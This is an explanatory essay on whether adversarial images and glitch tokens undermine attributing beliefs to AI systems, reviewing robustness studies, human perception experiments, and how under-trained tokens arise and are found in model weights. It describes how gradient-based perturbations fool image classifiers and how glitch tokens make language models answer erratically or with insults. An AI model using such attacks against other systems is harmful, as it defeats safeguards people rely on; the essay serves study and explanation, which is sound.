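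Whether the label is a mistake then depends on what we want the label for. Buckner goes further, saying that adversarial images usually have no ground truth because somebody generated them artificially. That seems too strong for the panda image. It shows a panda because the camera was pointed at one, and a faint change to the file doesn't alter that. His claim fits the nonsense patterns better, since they don't depict anything, although 99% confidence in "motorcycle" is still far too high.

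### Robustness and its explanations in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers remain easy to fool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models, published up to 2024, that were trained to resist adversarial changes. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model classified 93.6% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy fell to 75.28% under a standard attack with the 8/255 limit. Resisting attacks is harder on ImageNet, even when the attack may change the image only half as much. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven of the robust ImageNet classifiers tested were between 38.8% and 53.6% accurate under a standard attack.

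Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were less accurate on normal photographs, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the collection and the kind of change. We would expect this if robust training makes a network give up faint but useful patterns, though Ilyas and colleagues note that in some tasks a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from artificial data. The researchers had decided which features would be robust, and robust training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones.

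A newer explanation covers both altered photographs and nonsense patterns. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the number of independent directions in which all the possible pictures that a network would label "cat" with more than 90% confidence vary. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in at most 3,072 directions. Normal photographs of one category vary in about 10 or 20 directions, depending on the measure, while the pictures that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. Most of these pictures look like noise to a person. Because they extend in nearly every direction, any photograph of a truck is close to one of them, and a small change can make the network label it "cat".

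If so, "cat" is a mistake for both kinds of picture, because the network applies the label to a vast range of things that nobody would call a cat. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with fewer such directions would be harder to fool, and found this pattern across 18 networks. They made their pictures by adjusting random noise until the network was confident, so some of the variety they measured probably came from the noise. But the same method gave lower numbers for the more robust networks. The correlation doesn't show that the number of directions causes the vulnerability, or explain why training leaves a network with so many.

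Others trace the problem to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents this as at least one cause and possibly the main one. These explanations are compatible, since a faint pattern might be useful in normal photographs and also easy to disturb because many small changes add up. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that researchers no longer expect a single explanation for all adversarial vulnerability, and in August 2026 *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* still called the origins of adversarial examples an open area of research.

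## Images that fool people, and the argument from parity

As Lederman and Mahowald point out, nobody concludes from slips of the tongue that people have no beliefs. Someone who wants to explain machines by beliefs and goals can build an argument on that fact:

1. People sometimes fail in ways that their beliefs and goals don't explain.
2. Those failures don't stop us from attributing beliefs and goals to people.
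3. The strange failures of machines are similar in the respects that matter.
4. So those failures shouldn't stop us from attributing beliefs and goals to machines.

This is an argument from parity, which holds that like cases should be treated alike. Optical illusions also support its starting point. Dennett's man with the two buttons believes one line is longer because it looks longer to him, but no belief or wish explains why it looks that way. It will still look longer after he measures both lines and learns they are equal.

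We still attribute beliefs to this man because they predict nearly everything else he does, including that he will trust the ruler. We would not have this reason if everything he did were as puzzling as the illusion. So the argument applies only to a machine whose other behaviour we can predict well from beliefs and goals. That may be true of a chatbot, but an image classifier does nothing except label pictures. Even if the argument succeeds, it removes an objection to attributing beliefs without giving us a reason to attribute them.

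The dispute is mostly about whether human and machine failures are similar enough to support the argument. A modest version requires only that both people and machines occasionally fail because of how they are built, and otherwise behave predictably. A more demanding version requires that the same pictures mislead both, for much the same reasons, which experiments on people can test directly.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

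Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. People then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers had altered some photographs so that networks would choose the wrong label. The changes were visible, at up to 32 steps on a 255-step colour scale, but someone with time to look would generally still name the original animal or vegetable. The researchers counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people gave the unaltered photograph. If they had defined adversarial pictures as those that networks and people label differently, then by definition no adversarial picture could have fooled people.

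Any added noise makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also tested the same changes turned upside down, which hardly affected networks. Most people were less accurate when the changes were the right way up (22 of 35 people with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with the vegetables). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment, and estimates that the changes raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. By comparison, the altered pictures had a 57% to 89% success rate at fooling two networks that were not used to design them.

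Some of the extra mistakes may have happened only because the changes hid useful details. When 50 other people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong and 8.9% of the control pictures. But Elsayed and colleagues also ran a test in which neither answer was right. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered to make networks label it "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the networks' label more than half the time. Lost detail alone wouldn't make people prefer one wrong answer over the other.

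Beliefs explain part of these results. Someone who sees a spider for 63 milliseconds may well mistake it for a snake, and we can predict that she will do better with a longer look. But the short glimpse doesn't explain why people's wrong answers lean towards the label that networks tend to assign. Nothing these people believe or want would lead us to expect that, so it is a small human failure of the kind the parity argument depends on.

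The researchers kept the glimpses short partly because they thought this would make the brain work more like their networks, in which signals only travel forwards. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* describes a later experiment motivated by the same concern. People saw pictures for between 8 and 267 milliseconds and had 800 milliseconds to answer. If the title's conclusion is right, humans and machines still differ even when the glimpses are very short.

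### Guessing what a machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most of which showed people pictures that had fooled a network and asked them to guess the network's label. Some of the pictures were the nonsense patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had bred. One experiment had 400 participants, and the others had about 200 each. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines label even these images.

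Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. They objected that the share of people who beat chance doesn't measure how often people agreed with the network, and they calculated the average agreement instead.

| What people had to do | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
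| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Say what the picture is, using the same 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess the network's label for an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Guess the label for a photograph with an altered corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
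| Guess the label for a 3D object with an altered surface | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A person who guesses at random on 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. The probability of no matches is (47/48)⁴⁸, or about 0.364, and the probability of exactly one is 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷, or about 0.372. That leaves 0.264 for two or more. By this measure, 0.264 + 0.372/2, or 45%, of people guessing at random would be counted as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels matched the network on half of the pictures.

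Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, 200 people each saw ten of the nonsense patterns, each with four possible labels. When the three labels other than the network's were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers chose other labels that also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, a network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had chosen "volcano" from a thousand labels with over 99% confidence.

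Agreement also depended on the picture. When the researchers replaced the patterns that looked most like their labels with others that the network labelled just as confidently, agreement dropped from well above chance to below it. People did no better than chance on some patterns made to fool digit-reading networks and on new pictures of static. The last experiment used 20 pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Any two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the other labels also suited the picture.

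Guessing what fools a machine is different from being fooled. Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. A person who matches a golden blob with "bagel" believes that a machine gave a surprising answer, wants to guess it, and notices that bagels are round and golden. She doesn't believe she is looking at a bagel. Her beliefs and goals explain her guess, so it can't serve as an example of a human failure that they don't explain.

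When people guess a machine's mistaken label from what a picture looks like to them, they can often rule out labels that don't suit the picture at all, but they can hardly choose among several that do. Zhou and Firestone point out that a classifier has to pick a label from its list and has no way to indicate that something looks like a bagel without being one. This makes "bagel" a more reasonable answer for a golden blob, though it doesn't justify the network's confidence.

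They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but suggest that the reason may be our eyesight rather than how we recognize objects. Some such changes are too small to alter a pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that in other cases, such as a change of colour or an object in an unusual pose, people can see what fools a network and ignore it.

### Small changes and no time limit

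Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step scale, and let people look for as long as they liked. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. They saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

In one of these experiments, the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. People tended to choose the first copy when asked about cats and the second when asked about trucks, so they weren't just picking the clearer picture. Across the three experiments, people chose the copy the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance. Even changes of 2 steps had a measurable effect.

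It is hard to explain this result by what people believed or wanted, since nothing they knew about cats would lead us to expect them to choose one omelette over the other. But people can choose the more catlike of two omelettes without mistaking either for a cat. When they had to label a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors, even with the largest changes. The experiments are good evidence that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, which is part of what the demanding reading requires, but these patterns rarely cause people to misidentify a picture.

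### How much smaller the effects on people are

One objection to the parity argument is that these effects on people are too weak to compare with the effects on networks. With changes of 2 steps, people in the experiment with two competing labels chose the expected copy 52% of the time. A network that was not used to design the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the network's shift from chance was nearly eighteen times as large.

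In another experiment, however, people were easy to mislead. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose from nine animal labels. When the researchers designed the changes with a network trained to resist adversarial images, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. They also steered people to a particular wrong animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers.

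These changes were quite large. With each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers allowed changes with an overall length of up to 30, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that changes longer than about 20 prove little, because anyone can mislead people with a change that size by pasting another object into the picture. A person who then reports that object hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

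By the same measure, the changes to the briefly shown photographs had a length of 48.7. Given the size of the pictures and the limit of 2 steps, the smallest changes in the omelette experiment could be no longer than about 3.5. So the large effects on people come from changes that might have added features of another animal to the picture, while changes too small to do that have only weak effects.

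The difference in size counts against the demanding reading. It matters less on the modest reading, because people experience illusions and make slips of the tongue whether or not adversarial images also fool them. But people can often correct their mistakes. Someone who mistakes a spider for a snake will usually notice the error on a second look, and we can predict that she will. An ordinary classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" will give the same answer every time it receives the same file, so we have less reason to think that it knows the right answer and has only made a slip.

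### Nobody can compute a gradient for a brain

The comparison may also be unfair to machines. A researcher who has a network's weights can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the label, and use this to design a picture that fools the network. Nobody can do the same calculation for a brain. People in these experiments saw pictures designed to fool networks, so we would expect networks to be affected more. Perhaps people would be just as easy to fool if somebody could design pictures to target them directly.

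Guo and colleagues came closer to doing this with a monkey. They recorded from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that monkeys use to recognize objects. They couldn't calculate how each pixel affected these neurons, so they trained a network to imitate the neurons and designed the image changes that should affect the network most. They showed the monkey the changed images, used the recordings to improve the network, and repeated this over six days.

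To compare the neurons with units in artificial networks, the researchers divided the largest change they could cause in each one's response by the normal variation in its response to different photographs. Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, but units in two networks trained to resist adversarial images were slightly less sensitive. An image change of length 2.5 made one site respond to a dog, which normally drew one of its weakest responses, as strongly as it did to the category that normally drew its strongest. People detected smaller changes, of length 1, with only 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

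The figure for the neurons' sensitivity is a lower bound, because the imitation was imperfect. As the imitation improved between the second and sixth days, the measured effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold, and a better imitation might have revealed still more sensitivity. The researchers did not have this problem with the artificial networks, because they had full access to them. This difference in access supports the complaint that the usual comparison is unequal.

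In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on three monkeys to affect chosen neurons while barely disturbing others nearby. One site normally produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes per second, and nearly invisible changes to photographs raised its average to 514. The effects were generally weaker than the researchers' model predicted, but it predicted fairly well which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce.

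The researchers measured neurons and did not test what the monkeys saw, so neither experiment shows that the animals were fooled. Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why vision seems so stable when its neurons are so sensitive. Monkeys may be easy to fool, or the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. If the brain corrects them, sensitive neurons don't imply that people fail in the way a classifier does.

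Similar sensitivity doesn't mean that brains and networks respond to the same things. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared monkey visual cortex with nine networks trained to resist adversarial images. The training made the networks more like one another but no more like the monkey brain.

The human experiment in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* shows how much targeting matters. The researchers generated 1,008 images that two robust networks labeled differently, for example "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. When the images targeted a particular network, its choices matched people's only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the network. A prediction based on what most other people chose was right about 86% of the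 time.

The average is 50% partly because the two targeted networks always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer. But a network that classified the images as people do could have scored about 86% while the others did worse, and none of the four came close. When the images targeted other networks, the same four matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Targeting a network directly therefore makes its answers look considerably less like people's than they otherwise would.

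The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that they hadn't used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers hadn't targeted the people or these networks, so direct targeting can't explain the 14-percentage-point gap. The test may still have favoured people a little, because the images were designed to make networks of broadly similar kinds disagree.

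The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because nobody can target an individual directly. If so, people could be much more like networks than these experiments suggest. The monkey recordings make this more plausible, but nobody has yet shown such weaknesses in human behavior. For now, the parity argument is better supported if it relies on familiar human failures, such as illusions and slips of the tongue, than if it assumes that adversarial images would fool people as they do networks.

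## Glitch tokens and the training-data explanation

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", that make a model behave erratically when they appear in the input. An explanation based on training data is much better for predicting which strings will cause trouble than the idea that they were forbidden words, which gave no way to identify them in advance. But the training-data explanation doesn't help much in predicting what the model will answer instead.

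### How the tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins found strings that a model cannot repeat by accident, while sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, a similar model with openly available weights, into clusters of related tokens. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token closest to its centre. Over many runs the same few strings kept turning up, among them " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings had no obvious connection with the clusters and usually didn't belong to them.

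Many of these tokens have embeddings close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, the average token is at a distance of 1.003 from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is at 0.063, according to *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest norm, meaning that their embeddings lay closest to the zero point of the space.

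A token near the centroid is closer to typical tokens than they are to each other. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two typical embeddings lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centroid. If each is at a distance R from it, they are √(R² + R²), or about 1.41R, apart, while a token at the centroid is only R away from both. This helps explain why the same strings were the nearest neighbours of unrelated clusters. But being near the centroid isn't a reliable sign of a glitch token. In the largest version of GPT-2, the strange tokens were among the farthest from the centroid, and common words such as " It" and " That" were near it.

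To find more of them, Rumbelow and Watkins put each of the 50,257 tokens into a request to repeat it, and gave the requests to a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. A few thousand tokens seemed to fail. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, which left 374. They called 241 of the 374 "merely confused". Most were parts of familiar words that rarely appear alone: ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so were "truly weird", by a definition that the researchers admitted was fuzzy. Their examples, mostly from GPT-3, included these:

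| Kind of output | String to repeat | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Various | "I can't hear you." |
| Another word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Odd joke | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |
| Spelling out something else | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
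| Denial of access | Various | "You are not authorized to access this information." |

Some answers changed between attempts, even at a setting where the software always picks the most likely token and the same input should give the same output. When asked again about "StreamerBot", the model often evaded the question instead of repeating the insult. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

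The models must have trouble with the glitch tokens themselves, not just with strange strings, because they can copy random letters and digits but fail on tokens like "EStreamFrame". In their follow-up, the researchers showed three models a few examples of a string being repeated and then gave them a new one. GPT-J repeated all of 100 English words and all of 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 82 words, 89 nonsense strings and 18 glitch tokens, and the largest repeated 98, 94 and 43.

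### How a token goes untrained

Rumbelow and Watkins's partial explanation for glitch tokens is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web content but trained its models on more carefully selected text, so some tokens may have appeared very rarely in training.

The origins of the strings support the training-data explanation. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, the third post in the series, traced several of them, including SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan, to the usernames of people on a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, posting one number after another. Other strings came from the code of online shops, game logs, and the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

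Suppose the text sample a developer uses to build a model's vocabulary includes a forum where the same username appears beside thousands of posts. The pieces of the name occur together so often that the byte-pair program keeps merging them until the whole name is one token. The program counts occurrences regardless of their source, so a name that is common on one website can enter the vocabulary ahead of words that people use everywhere. The developer then finalizes the vocabulary and selects better text for training the model, leaving out the forum.

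During training, the model uses a token's embedding only when that token appears in the text. If a token never appears, the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding is zero at every step, so gradient updates leave the embedding at its random starting values. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. If weight decay shrinks an unused embedding by 0.001% per step, the embedding will be about 5% of its original length after 300,000 steps.

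The model's output has a different problem. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies its final list of numbers h by that token's row uᵢ in an output table and adds up the results, so that zᵢ = uᵢ · h. From the formulas for the probabilities and the loss, the slope for that row is

∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)h,

where yᵢ is 1 if token i really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never appears, yᵢ is always 0, and each step changes its row by −η · pᵢ · h, where η is the step size. Training therefore keeps lowering the score of this token in every context it meets, and never once raises it.

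When a user later types " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model looks up an embedding that training has hardly shaped. It receives no letters, so it can't copy the spelling as a person would. It has also learned to give that token almost no probability, so it would probably fail to write the token even if something else in the input identified it. A nonsense string causes neither problem because the tokenizer cuts it into short pieces that are common in other text.

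Tokens like this are called under-trained because they are in the vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Under-training is a matter of degree, and a token that appeared fifty times may work in some requests and fail in others.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

This account suggests a way to find the tokens without asking the model to repeat anything. All the tokens that never appear receive their pushes from the same lists h, so their rows in the output table should end up pointing in similar directions. Sander Land and Max Bartolo (2024) turned this into a measurement. They started with vocabulary entries that they knew were unused, such as placeholders, and averaged their rows to get a reference row ū. In its simplest form, their indicator for token i is the cosine distance

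dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · ū) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖ū‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of a row. A value near 0 means that the row points the same way as those of the unused entries, and a value of 1 means that it is perpendicular to them.

Some models use the same table to look up embeddings and score outputs. Others use separate tables, and in those models Land and Bartolo could also look for undertrained tokens using the length of the embedding, ‖eᵢ‖, because weight decay shrinks the embeddings of tokens that never appear in training. The idea about small norms that Rumbelow and Watkins rejected therefore works in some models.

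Checking the indicators requires knowing how often each token appeared in training. Most companies don't publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its model OLMo. Land and Bartolo compared their indicators with the token counts in that text and found that the tokens that looked most suspicious in the weights were the ones that had appeared rarely or not at all. This is stronger evidence than the origins of the usernames, because it ties the state of the weights to a count that anyone can repeat.

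Land and Bartolo also asked models to repeat the most suspicious tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. GPT-NeoX and OLMo form a natural experiment because they use the same tokenizer but were trained on different text. The tokenizer was built on GPT-NeoX's training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 of the 993 tokens they tested in GPT-NeoX, and 178 in OLMo.

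The eighteenfold difference in failures between the two models is what we would expect from the training-data explanation. If some strings were troublesome in themselves, or if this tokenizer cut text badly, the two models should have had similar numbers of failures. It is also hard to see why a model would want to avoid saying certain words only when its tokenizer came from somewhere else. The models also differ in size and in other details of their training, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training text.

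### Tracing " practition"

The ten failures in GPT-NeoX show that training the tokenizer and the model on the same text doesn't prevent every case. The string " practition", from Rumbelow and Watkins's list, shows how a token can become rare even when the text doesn't change. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces most of the list to its sources but says that the origin of " practition" will probably remain a mystery, since it isn't an English word and could have come from anywhere.

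Lao Mein, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, searched OpenWebText in 2024. In this public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, " practition" appeared as a separate token only 13 times. Most of these were misspellings, such as "practitioneers", or words broken at the end of a line. The common words " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Token numbers follow the order in which the byte-pair program made its merges. The fragment " practition" is number 17,629, " practitioners" is 24,068 and " practitioner" is 32,110, so the program made the fragment first, as a step toward the longer words. Once it had merged the fragment with "ers" and "er", the tokenizer turned nearly every occurrence into one of the longer tokens, leaving the fragment only in misspellings. The fragment was common when the program chose it and rare by the time the model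 trained, which would have happened even if the tokenizer and the model had used the same text.

*Pruned BPE* (2026) points out that standard byte-pair encoding keeps every such fragment in the vocabulary. *LiteToken* (2026) compares the fragments to scaffolding. For example, " includ" may rarely be used once " include", " includes" and " including" have their own tokens. Miyashita's *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that these leftover fragments make up about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers.

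Both causes can occur in the same vocabulary. In *From Where Words Come* (2026), researchers built a tokenizer from computer code, trained a model with it, and traced the under-trained tokens to their sources. Some, such as "PHPFHIR", came from a single software project whose code repeated the project's name. Others, such as "verride" and "urrent", were pieces of words that programmers use often.

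Token numbers alone can help identify likely glitch tokens before anyone trains a model. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, so the program completed the username immediately after making the fragment. This suggests that the fragment hardly ever appeared without "Fan" after it, and that a model would seldom see it alone. Lao Mein proposed searching the vocabulary list for such close pairs.

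He also doubted that developers had removed the source text for most glitch tokens, as Rumbelow and Watkins had suggested. His alternative explanation, that the tokens are leftovers, is convincing for " practition". But it can't explain the difference between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer and therefore have the same leftovers. Many leftovers, such as "ysics", also cause only mild trouble, perhaps because misspellings and broken lines give the model at least a few examples to learn from. OpenAI never released the text it used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so outsiders can't count how many of those models' glitch tokens have each cause.

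### What under-training leaves unexplained

Someone who knows a token's history can predict that the model will probably fail to repeat it, but not that it will write "distribute". According to the follow-up post, a reader asked another OpenAI model for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it listed "disperse", "allocate", "circulate" and several similar words. Apparently these models treated the token as if it were the word "distribute". That would explain why ChatGPT gave the answer so reliably, but nobody has shown why the embedding should resemble this word rather than another.

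The same reader's results show how much glitch tokens differ. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, the model listed "cryptocurrency", "blockchain" and "mining", so it must have learned something about him. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and, for a while, " Smartstocks" as "406". Both names belong to people from the counting forum, so a few of their posts may have stayed in the training text.

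The model may instead respond as if the string were missing from the request, which would make "I can't hear you" a sensible reply. When people asked ChatGPT for a poem about certain glitch tokens, it often wrote about itself, and Rumbelow and Watkins at first suspected that it was reading the request as having no subject. But when they left the subject blank, ChatGPT either asked what they meant or wrote verses about emptiness, so a missing string doesn't seem to explain the poems about itself.

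The insults are even harder to explain, because the string "?????-?????-" led GPT-3 to crudely call Watkins an idiot, and the third post found no source for the string. Rumbelow and Watkins also estimated that about 15% of GPT-3's many thousands of answers contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without difficulty. They found no sign of this pattern in GPT-2 or GPT-J. They suspected that the fragment had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but OpenAI had not made those public.

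The wording of a request can make such answers seem to have a hidden meaning. One reader gave a model a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its inner state and objectives, and asked for a sentence in that language. The model wrote that it was a powerful being, able to distribute its code across the universe. When the reader sent the same request without the tokens, the model wrote that it was a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential, so most of the drama had evidently come from the request.

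The training-data explanation lets us identify in advance a group of tokens that are likely to fail, which the forbidden-word reading did not let us do. It does not explain the specific answers a model gives to those tokens. That would require tracing a token's embedding through that model's layers, and the answer might have been different if training had started from different random weights.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

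Glitch tokens have persisted even though developers know their cause. In January 2025, Willison described an exploration that found many of them in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. When asked to repeat " Nameeee", the models treated it as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

Miyashita examined the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released openly in 2025, without running it. The method finds the main directions of the output table and adds up the size of each row's components along them:

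score(i) = Σₖ |uᵢ · vₖ|,

where the vₖ are those directions, each of length 1. A short row gets a low score, so this is close to the old idea about small norms. The lowest scores belonged to reserved entries that the model never uses. Slightly higher came a cluster of Chinese phrases from lottery and gambling spam, along with one token that Chinese and Japanese users already knew as a glitch token. Altogether 9,819 entries, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, fell below the cut-off. They are only candidates, because Miyashita set the cut-off by a rule of thumb and didn't test how the model handles each of them. The spam does fit the explanation well, since it is the sort of text that is plentiful in a raw scrape of the web and that developers remove before training.

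Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested behaviour directly. They asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. The results for six of the models are:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
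| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a single wrong answer counts here, whereas Land and Bartolo required the model to give the right token almost no probability. Some of the failures probably have little to do with under-training. The two Llama models share a vocabulary and presumably learned from much the same text, so under-training should affect similar numbers of tokens in both. The smaller model failed to repeat 17% more tokens than the larger, but failed at least one task on 39% more. The two Gemma models show the same pattern, with differences of 8% and 34%. The broader count therefore seems to include many failures caused by ordinary weakness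 at spelling and counting, and the repetition figures are a better guide to glitch tokens in the original sense.

Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitches in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. A researcher had predicted some of GPT-5's failures from gpt-oss. Glitches in these three models are harder to study because the companies keep the weights private.

Most people will never type " SolidGoldMagikarp", but some newer glitch tokens are easy to type by accident. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly described an icon library. Without the space, "fortawesome" became a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. The researchers could fix most such failures without changing the model, by giving it the same text as a different series of tokens.

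## Lacking a capacity versus failing to show it

The model that took "fortawesome" for a game could describe the icon library well enough once a space split the name into ordinary tokens. It apparently had the knowledge but failed to show it. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it shows under particular conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and if she gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, she may only have run out of memory. But if she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because she never learned the language, she lacks the competence.

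Whether a system lacks knowledge or only fails to show it affects what we can conclude about its beliefs. If it knows something but can't show it under certain conditions, we can still attribute the belief to it, and we should expect it to succeed when conditions improve. If it lacks the knowledge, we were wrong to attribute the belief to it.

### Infants, a chimpanzee and fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) takes his examples from research on children and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows, which require no dexterity. Infants stared longer at an object that floated in mid-air than at one that rested on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

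A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, perhaps only because it has the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract.

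Firestone asks for the same care with machines and proposes three rules, each based on experiments with images. One rule is to give machines human limitations. Human eyes blur fine detail, while a network receives the exact number for every pixel. For their experiment with very short glimpses, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool networks that received the pictures through a model of the retina. Some of the changes that still worked after this blurring also made a cat look rather doglike to people.

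Another rule is to give people the same limitations as machines, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from a network's labels. Where neither approach is suitable, Firestone recommends giving people and machines different versions of the task. For example, people can recognize an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapses if the patch gets slightly smaller. One research group chose such patches by testing people, found that networks' accuracy on them declined gradually, and concluded that people recognize objects in a fundamentally different way. When another group chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as suddenly as people's had.

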